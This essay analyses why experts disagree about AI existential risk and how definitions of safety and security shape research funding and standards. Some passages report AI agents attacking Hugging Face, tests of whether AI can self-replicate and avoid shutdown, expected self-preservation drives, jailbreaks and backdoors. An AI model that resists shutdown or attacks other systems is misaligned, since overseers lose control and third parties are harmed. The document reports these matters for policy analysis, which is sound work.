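Suppose two doctors disagree about whether their hospital should let an AI model recommend drug doses. They may disagree about a fact, such as how many errors the model made last month, or about a forecast, such as whether next year's version will make fewer. They may have a causal disagreement about whether the model's warnings help doctors catch mistakes or make them stop checking. If one doctor calls the model safe when it makes fewer errors than people do, and the other calls it safe only if it never recommends a fatal dose, their disagreement is definitional. If they disagree about whether saving nurses' time is worth a few more minor errors, their disagreement is evaluative, meaning it is about what is good or bad.

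The hospital can count the errors, wait for the next version or run a trial of the warnings. The doctors can clear up a definitional disagreement by saying what they mean, but an evaluative one may need a compromise. A dispute over measures of success can be definitional, evaluative or both, because choosing a measure involves deciding what "safe" means and which harms matter most.

### Podcast arguments about extinction

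Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used these five categories to sort arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series that often covers AI. Their material covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's views into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the results and made the final choice.

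The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same subject, even if the speakers had never met. For existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions gave 9,182 pairs by different speakers. The models kept a pair only if no one could consistently hold both conclusions, which left 7,526. They found at least one specific clash between the arguments in 7,477 of these pairs. They labeled a clash a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

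One pair consists of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models found seven clashes between them, three of which were roots:

- LeCun forecasts that AI will improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards at each step. Yampolskiy forecasts systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
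- LeCun believes that well-behaved AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
- LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy denies that this record applies to disasters nobody can recover from.

The models classed these as one forecasting, one causal and one factual disagreement. The other four clashes followed from the first. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so the models found no conflict of values.

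The table gives the average share of each kind of root in three debates.

| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Pairs of arguments | 7,477 | 833 | 255 |

In the debate on existential risk, about two-thirds of the roots are causal beliefs or forecasts, and only one in 25 is a definition. Forecasts make up 10.7% of the premises in these arguments but 25.7% of the roots, while current and past facts make up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the roots. The guests' frequent talk about the future therefore explains only part of the pattern.

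Definitions and values together account for 40% of the roots in the debate about human relationships, which is over whether AI companions can replace human company. (Koçak and colleagues call this debate "S-risk", a term that other writers use for risks of suffering on a vast scale.) Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest her measurements, but he disagreed with her measure of success, because he doubted that comfort from a machine counts as the good that people want from company. The difference from the other debates is only suggestive, because this one had just 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Neither definitions nor values made up a statistically significantly larger share of the roots than of the premises.

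### What the 4% leaves out

The method probably undercounts definitional disagreements because it discards pairs of conclusions that one person could consistently hold. Those pairs include many of the cases in which people seem to disagree only because they define a term differently. For example, one person can believe both that the email firm's filter stops the most attacks and that it leaves the highest expected loss, so the models would have recorded no disagreement between the firm's two advisers.

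The models discarded 18% of the pairs on existential risk for this reason and 74% of those on human relationships. A rough upper limit comes from assuming that all 1,656 discarded pairs on existential risk were purely definitional:

(1,656 × 100% + 7,477 × 4.0%) ÷ 9,133 = 21%

If all the evaluative roots also count as differences over the measure of success, the upper limit rises to just over 30%. The true figure is probably much lower, since many discarded pairs must simply have dealt with different aspects of the subject. So definitions and values don't explain most of the dispute over existential risk, provided that the models labelled the remaining clashes correctly. For human relationships, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 78% for definitions alone, so definitions could be the main cause of that dispute or a minor one.

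The labels are open to question too. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A person could accept much of both, just as most people consider aircraft safe although nobody can guarantee that none will crash. One of their smaller clashes is between LeCun's gradual safeguards and Yampolskiy's standard of software that runs for a century without a single bug. The models classed it as causal, but the two men also differ over what counts as success. The label is still defensible because Yampolskiy's standard depends on his belief that there is no second chance. If LeCun convinced him that failures were recoverable, he would have much less reason to insist on that standard.

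Speakers also leave many definitions unstated. The models had to infer 39.7% of the definitional premises and 42.5% of the evaluative ones from the rest of the argument. If two guests use "control" in different senses without saying so, a model may well assign both the same meaning and then classify their disagreement as causal.

Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. But nobody similarly checked how the models had classified the disagreements. On existential risk, the first two models both found 74% of the disagreements in the final list. When they found the same disagreement, they classified it the same way 85% of the time. This level of agreement is high enough to trust the large difference between causal and definitional roots, but not to treat the 4.0% figure as precise.

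### Forecasters with a shared definition

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a test by giving both sides the same definition. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about existential risk from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

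An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant that the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

At the start, the median forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. At the end they were 0.12% and 20%. Although both groups used the same written definition and date, the concerned group's final forecast was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics'. By the test for disputes about measures, this dispute is not about the measure.

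Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of participants. The concerned group would worry somewhat less if no such evidence appeared, while most sceptics thought it very unlikely to appear.

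The groups also trusted different people. The institute asked participants how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed theirs. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were usually wrong about the future. Disagreements about what counts as good evidence fit poorly into the five categories. Koçak and colleagues generally classed them as evaluative and acknowledge that their scheme does not separate them from disagreements about values, so the 11.1% for values includes some disputes that are mainly about evidence.

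### Wider harms and longer horizons

The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in people's well-being. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This question differs from the one about existential catastrophe in both the harm and the period, but a third set of forecasts makes it possible to separate the two changes.

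| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

When the gap is measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing comes from widening the definition of harm, which makes the ratio 36 times smaller. Extending the period makes it only another 3.5 times smaller. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap, and all the narrowing comes from the longer period. The ratio is a better guide to how differently the groups see the evidence. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care more about percentage points, because expected harm depends on them. Extending the period first might change how much of the narrowing each change accounts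 for. Each figure is also the median answer to a separate question, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

An earlier tournament run by the institute found a similar pattern with the date held fixed. Its experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and its superforecasters put it at 1%. For a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The wider definition reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 6 to about 2 but increased the gap from 5 percentage points to 11. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

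The wider definition affects the ratio so much because the two groups disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe rather than a lesser harm. The sceptics thought a bad outcome of some kind by 2100 was about 60 times as likely as an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it less than twice as likely. Many sceptics could imagine AI doing terrible damage but thought killing everyone would remain very difficult. The sceptics even gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI. Whether someone counts as a sceptic therefore depends partly on which harm the question is about.

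The effect of the longer period reflects the groups' different forecasts of when the danger would come. The concerned group placed nearly all of its 40% before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of the danger later. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Karger concludes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about the timing.

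The definition of acceptable risk can matter more than the estimated probability. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Two people who agree that even 1% is too high could support the same law while disagreeing about whether the risk is 1% or 25%.

Shared wording can also hide a disagreement. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at about 90%. The institute defined the term as AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger suspects the groups may have had different ideas of how capable such a system would be. Some sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, and that AI would also need physical abilities to do severe harm.

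In another case, two concerned participants drew opposite conclusions from the same question, partly because one followed its definition more closely than the other. The institute asked how a year of economic growth above 15% would change their forecasts. One, under the pseudonym Vincent, took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and put the risk at 60% if it happened and about 14% if it did not. The other, called Stella, noticed that the question did not count production by AI outside human control. She therefore took such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and put the risk at 1% if it happened and about 20% if it did not.

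These results come from 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose because they disagreed. The institute also supplied the definitions, so the study can't show how much people disagree when they use their own. In its summary of the project, the institute lists the effect of better definitions as an open question.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wanted to know why Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and LeCun put it below 1%. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

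The answers Field analyzed formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Field concludes that some disagreements come from different ideas of what AI is.

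Most of the beliefs in the clusters are forecasts or causal claims, not definitions. For example, an experiment could show whether a system resists being turned off, whatever anyone calls it. The survey also defined AGI for everyone as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Its results therefore can't show how much disagreement comes from people defining the term differently.

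Field also found that many experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% of those surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstated the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

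The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field asked respondents to read a short passage about AI, usually a warning about the dangers of technology, and it barely changed their opinions. The institute's sceptics also did not become much more worried after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

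The wording of a question made a large difference, though. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but a journalist could use the first figure to report that experts are worried and the second to report that many are not.

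The low response rate is a serious limit, since people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The comparison between professions is also weak. Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics with the claim that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. But the safety researchers' published averages are consistent with a group of only seven people, and most of those in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

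### Comparing the four communities

All three studies mainly compare people who are more worried about AI with people who are less worried, but disputes between security, machine-learning safety, alignment and policy often divide people who are all worried. A security engineer who blames an attack on a bad sandbox and an alignment researcher who blames the model would both count as pessimists, so the podcast study would not have paired them. Field had no separate category for security specialists or policymakers.

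The podcast study hints that it matters in these disputes which risk people are discussing. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine argued that current systems are dangerous because they are unreliable and people misuse them, not because they are too capable. The models classed this conclusion as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. Of the 1,047 conclusions that dealt with more than one topic, the models classed 174 differently on different topics.

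Different measures explained part of the disagreement over jailbreaks and open weights. This is consistent with measures playing a larger role outside the dispute over extinction, but it doesn't tell us what percentage of disagreement they explain. These cases were chosen because the measures differed, so they can't show how common such disputes are.

### A direct test

Researchers could test the claim by asking people from all four communities to judge the same events, such as a new jailbreak, an escape from a sandbox and the release of a model's weights. Participants would say whether each event had made the world less safe and which measure they had used to decide. Their answers would show whether the communities use different measures, which none of the three studies establishes.

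The researchers would then assign pairs of people from different communities at random to four conditions. Some pairs would keep their own measures and forecasts. Others would have to use a common measure, such as expected deaths over five years, or common assumptions, such as how soon an equally capable open model will appear. The last group would get both. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

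| Share of pairs that disagree | Own forecasts | Common forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Own measures | 40% | 16% |
| Common measure | 28% | 6% |

In this example, a common measure removes 12 of the original 40 points when people keep their own forecasts, and 10 when they already share the same forecasts. Differences in measures would therefore explain 25% to 30% of the disagreement. Common forecasts remove 22 to 24 points, or 55% to 60%. The remaining 6 points would come from something else, such as causal beliefs or distrust of the facts supplied.

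Participants would also need a chance to reject the common measure. A security engineer might accept an estimate of expected deaths and still object that a broken guardrail matters even if nobody dies. That objection is about values, and an experiment that imposed the measure would wrongly record it as a resolved disagreement about definitions. A 50% forecast is also ambiguous, because it may reflect strong evidence on both sides or almost none. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and against it.

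Such an experiment would be large but feasible. To detect a fall from 40% to 28% by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 240 independent pairs in each condition, or nearly 2,000 people in all. Fewer people would be enough if each person judged several cases. The researchers should also count pairs that agree at first but disagree once they share a measure. The institute's two groups might have gone from agreement to disagreement in this way if they had spelled out what they meant by "powerful AI".

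## Effects on funding

A funder has to decide in advance what it will pay for. If its criteria use one definition of success, reviewers may reject good work that aims at another. Definitions could therefore affect who gets money even if they explain little of the dispute about extinction risk.

### A stop sign and two US programmes

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in partnership with the private funders Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF wrote that the programme would succeed if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to use in unpredictable environments and back the explanation with rigorous evidence.

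NSF required applicants to state what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold and how they would test it. For grants above $800,000, they also had to experiment on a real system. NSF ruled out work that improves safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, as well as research on securing systems against adversaries.

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) set out a four-year programme in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, would fund defences against people who deceive a model by manipulating its inputs or training data. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack and excluded work on defences against single attacks. It planned to test the defences against attackers who knew everything about the model, attackers who could only send it queries and attackers who knew almost nothing. Teams that built defences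 could not also build the tests.

When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it gave the example of a self-driving car that reads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Snow and rust on a sign could cause the same crash as stickers that a vandal chose to fool the car. NSF's programme could fund research on the snow and rust but not on the stickers, which were the kind of problem GARD was created to study. DARPA called such attacks an "acute safety challenge", so the two agencies did not mean the same thing by "safety".

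Qi and colleagues cite the two programmes as evidence that grantmakers separate safety from security. NSF's exclusion seems to have held. NSF later announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, and none of its summaries describes a defence against an attacker. The closest is a University of Virginia project that looks for "adversarial scenarios" in which self-driving software fails. These are rare but realistic road situations in which nobody is trying to cause a crash. The researchers still look for large losses, as a security researcher would, so NSF had excluded a kind of threat without excluding the mathematical method used to study it.

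### Whether the exclusion reduced security research

It is much less clear that the exclusion reduced total spending on security, because NSF also has a cybersecurity programme, to which the engineer with the stickers could have applied. NSF expected to spend $69 million a year under a later call for that programme, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*. In that call, NSF added the security of generative AI to the topics of interest and asked every applicant to describe a threat model or a specific risk.

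That budget covers all of cybersecurity, so it does not show how much went to AI. If a fifth of the safety programme's $10 million a year would have gone to security without the exclusion, the missing $2 million would equal about 3% of the cybersecurity programme's budget. Some of the rejected applicants might also have found money there. Other countries also funded this work. A week after NSF published its safety call, Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, Cyberagentur (2023), opened a five-year programme on protecting machine learning from manipulation, its largest on AI security until then.

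NSF's call gives no reason for the exclusion. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, traces the safety programme to concern about robots and other autonomous systems. According to Federal News Network, NSF wanted to apply lessons from the safety of bridges and airplanes, whose builders plan mostly for weather and wear. NSF was most likely dividing work between two programmes, rather than treating attacks as unimportant. If so, the criterion determined which programme could fund a proposal, which is a real effect but smaller than Qi and colleagues' comparison might suggest. The security programme has also lasted longer. NSF describes it as still active, apart from its education grants, while the safety call, which covered only two years of funding, has been archived.

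DARPA's own criteria changed more sharply. GARD's teams had to work with published attacks, and inventing new ones was out of scope. This kept the money on defence, but teams could show only that their defences withstood known attacks. Nasr and colleagues later broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. By 2025, DARPA was recruiting attackers for its SABER programme, which was to assemble a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and try it on military AI, including a ground vehicle and a drone. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency told a team that knew only offensive hacking that its bid would "definitely be competitive".

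### Criteria and sums at three funders

Open Philanthropy also changed its position on attacks. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety, expecting to spend about $40 million. The areas included jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers trained into a model), whereas the NSF programme it had co-funded two years earlier excluded work against adversaries. Open Philanthropy listed jailbreaks together with unintentional misalignment, which suggests it valued attacks partly for what they reveal about a model's own behaviour.

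The UK's AI Security Institute has funded different aims through separate schemes. In October 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it offered grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic safety", which concerns the society and infrastructure around AI systems. This could include a study of how banks can withstand deepfakes. The first round was worth £4 million. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend, which could include experiments on models that deceive their developers.

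The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the broadest criteria of the three. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme, lists its four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, which he now considers only one part of the problem. The foundation has widened its definition of success and funds more kinds of work as a result.

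| Programme | What the funder wants to improve | Stated sum |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, learning-enabled systems (2023) | Evidence that a system stays safe in unpredictable conditions | $20 million over two years |
| NSF, cybersecurity | Protection against a stated threat | $69 million a year for all of cybersecurity |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety (2025) | Understanding and control of models that might misbehave | About $40 million |
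| UK institute, Alignment Project (2025) | Control of AI systems and their fit with human intentions | Over £15 million at launch |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience (2026) | Society's ability to limit AI's risks and use its benefits | Over $130 million in grants close to final |

The sums cover different periods, and none of them measures how much each dollar has reduced existential risk. The narrower criteria make it easier to predict which proposals will not qualify, but "resilience" excludes very little. Zaremba's plans for pandemics, for example, include measures to make dangerous materials harder to obtain as well as medicines for use in an outbreak.

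When a definition is this broad, the list of areas matters more than the definition. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* named three initial areas for the resilience programme: young people, biosecurity and model safety. By about June, Zaremba had added cybersecurity. A group that helps hospitals patch their software therefore fell within the listed areas only after this addition, although the programme's name stayed the same. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability, which may have prompted the addition, but the Foundation has not said so.

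### How much of the $25 billion is for resilience

In October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and AI resilience combined, without saying how the money would be divided. Zaremba repeats the combined figure in a footnote and says only that the money will come "in the years ahead". Woollaston's article on the meanings of resilience gives $25 billion as the commitment to resilience alone, which the Foundation's own documents do not support.

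By June, the Foundation had announced $100 million in grants for life sciences and was finalising more than $130 million for resilience. The resilience funding is about 0.5% of the $25 billion total. Resilience might eventually receive a tenth of the total or nine-tenths, and either would be consistent with what the Foundation has published.

The press has also misdescribed a nearer target of at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. The headline of Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026) assigns the whole sum to lost jobs, but Taylor had spread it over life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. In August, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it was well on its way to the target, but again gave no separate figure for resilience. So $130 million is the best available figure for the resilience programme, and it is large by the Foundation's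 past standards. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* found that the nonprofit had reported total expenses of $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company.

How much the Foundation can eventually give also depends on OpenAI's business. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion in October 2025, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of this wealth is on paper rather than in cash for grants. The Foundation will have more to spend on protecting people from AI's harms if OpenAI sells more AI, but it may have to give less if the company's value falls sharply, even if those harms are growing.

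### Money that follows events

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI the company committed $1 billion, separate from the Foundation's commitment. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers organisations that protect essential services subsidised access to its cybersecurity models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the announcement to the scrutiny OpenAI had faced since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

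Nothing suggests that OpenAI had changed its definition of success in those weeks. The attack and wider alarm about AI-enabled hacking better explain the timing, though OpenAI may have planned the programme earlier. It also has a commercial reason to get defenders used to its products. The value of a gift in kind depends on how the giver prices it. If access that sells for $1,000 costs the company $200 to provide, access worth $1 billion to customers would cost it $200 million. A hospital also can't use model access to pay another technician, even if that is what it most needs.

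Political concerns can also direct money within a field. One specialist, who moved from Australian national security to AI security in 2020, says effective altruists did not then treat AI security as a cause area, their term for a field that deserves money and careers. They do now, but in the specialist's experience they mostly mean stopping China from stealing American companies' models. The specialist fears that funders will neglect attacks on the AI systems that ordinary organisations use, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. Gekker and colleagues rank both kinds of work among their priorities, so the experts they consulted, at least, do consider ordinary users.

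### What companies would buy

In 2023 the same specialist started a company for AI security research and training, but found no grants and almost no market. Most organisations had little interest in highly capable AI or long-term risks, but would pay for help with privacy, regulation and their reputations.

This is the testimony of one specialist, who sells training in the subject. The claim about grants cannot be true worldwide, because DARPA had been funding defences since 2019 and the German programme opened that year. It may well have been true of Australia or of funders connected with effective altruism. The claim about companies is easier to believe because it fits their incentives.

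Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees can spend $100,000 on privacy advice that removes a 10% chance of a $2 million fine. The advice saves $200,000 in expectation, so it is worth buying. Suppose the same $100,000 could instead remove a one-in-a-billion chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive. That would save 8.3 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each, which is very cheap by the standards governments use. But it would save only one-millionth of a life in expectation among the firm's own employees. The directors could fully accept existential risk as the right measure of success and still buy the privacy advice, because nearly all the benefit of the other purchase goes to people outside the firm.

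A law could change this by making the firm pay for risks it imposes on others. The specialist is optimistic about regulation because compliance rules create training budgets, and people trained with that money may later work on larger risks. A legal definition of success would then affect spending even though the customers' own beliefs about success had not changed.

### When researchers adapt to the money

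Funding can also influence how people measure success. The specialist's company advertises its course in terms of compliance, governance and employability, but the course also covers attacks on models and the risks of very capable AI. Money has changed how the company advertises it more than what the course teaches. Something similar has happened with resilience. Woollaston reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year, and that companies from startups to IT giants are launching tools under that name. Such a launch doesn't change what a company measures if the tool is only renamed backup software.

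Researchers have the same incentive when they apply for grants. NSF returned safety proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation. An engineer who studies misread stop signs could write one proposal about errors caused by weather for NSF's safety programme and another about errors caused by vandals for its security programme, with much the same experiments in both. If NSF funded both, a list of grants would show one safety project and one security project, which would exaggerate the difference between the two fields.

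Funding may also change the research itself. Zaremba wants to support independent institutions that evaluate model safety, and his Foundation controls OpenAI, whose models they would presumably evaluate. An institution that depended on its grants might come to prefer tests on which OpenAI does well. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect, because each test could be reasonable on its own.

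A funder could use NunoSempere's comparison of applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost to find out how much its grants change what researchers measure. Suppose 20% of each group had published results against an adaptive attacker before applying. Three years later, 50% of the winners and 40% of the losers have done so. The winners' share rose by 30 percentage points, but 20 of those points would probably have come without the grant, because the losers' share rose by 20 points. The grant would then account for about 10 points. NSF could start this comparison with the proposals and reviews it already has.

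## Effects on standards and government institutes

A standard can affect every company that sells a given kind of product, including companies whose engineers would have chosen a different measure of success, whereas NSF's criteria affected only the researchers who applied for its grants. Many standards are voluntary, but customers may demand compliance, and regulators may use the standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

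### What counts as passing

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Under its specified conditions, a safe system never creates "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered", while a secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Safety is therefore measured by harm outside the system, but NIST leaves the exact metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two hospitals could both follow the framework and accept very different death rates from the same chatbot.

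NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, last revised in 2024, has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last requires that "assets and operations affected by a cybersecurity incident are restored". This makes recovery a measure of success but sets no time limit, so a firm that takes two months to recover meets the requirement just as one that takes two hours does. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which applies the framework to AI. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026. According to KPMG, NIST wants organisations to use the profile with both frameworks, and regulators may come to treat it as a benchmark for diligence.

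ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) the same month. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. ETSI requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". This is the principle of least privilege, which also underlies the NCSC's advice. Success under this principle means limiting the damage a system can do.

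The standard also requires developers and operators to test a system's security before its release, and to write, test and maintain a recovery plan. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state and use independent security testers. The standard sets no attack success rate at which a system automatically fails. Operators may weigh the cost of each control against their own tolerance for risk, and ETSI warns that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with the controls in place.

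MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmark, which sends a model thousands of prompts on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm and grades it by its share of unsafe answers. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a share below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts. MLCommons assigns the lower grades by comparing the model with a reference system, so an unchanged model could lose its grade if MLCommons adopted a safer reference.

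The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most powerful models comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to define and justify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk, and to decide whether each model meets them.

| Document | One requirement | Measure | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Harm outside the system | The organisation |
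| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Restored assets and operations after an incident | Recovery | The organisation |
| ETSI baseline | Only the permissions the system needs | Bounded damage | The developer or operator |
| AILuminate | Under 0.1% unsafe answers for the top grade | Prevention rate on test prompts | MLCommons |
| EU Code of Practice | Justified criteria for accepting systemic risk | Residual risk | The developer |

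Only MLCommons sets a numerical pass mark, which it can do because it controls the prompts. The other documents have to cover everything from a hospital chatbot to a trading agent. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its safety properly without first defining the conditions in which it will operate. That is a good reason to leave the pass mark open, but doing so lets a company truthfully claim to follow a standard while revealing little about its product's level of risk. Khlaaf warned in 2023 that the language of compliance could create a false sense of safety. A company could also have excellent risk management and still sell a dangerous product. Khlaaf distinguishes risk management, an organisation's continuous process for handling its risks, from risk assessment, which identifies and evaluates the risks of a particular system.

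### Common tests and custom tests

In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework, which NIST was still revising in August 2026. That instruction affects which harms the framework mentions, but not the distinction between safety and security.

In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Two weeks later, it released a draft of a different approach, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

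A common test allows comparisons between systems, while a custom test can match the conditions in which a system will work, as Khlaaf recommends. But a company that designs its own test can choose one that its product will pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. This is overstated, since the UK's AI Security Institute also tests leading models and found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The concern about who chooses the test is still fair, and it applies more to custom tests than to common ones.

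### Britain drops "safety"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

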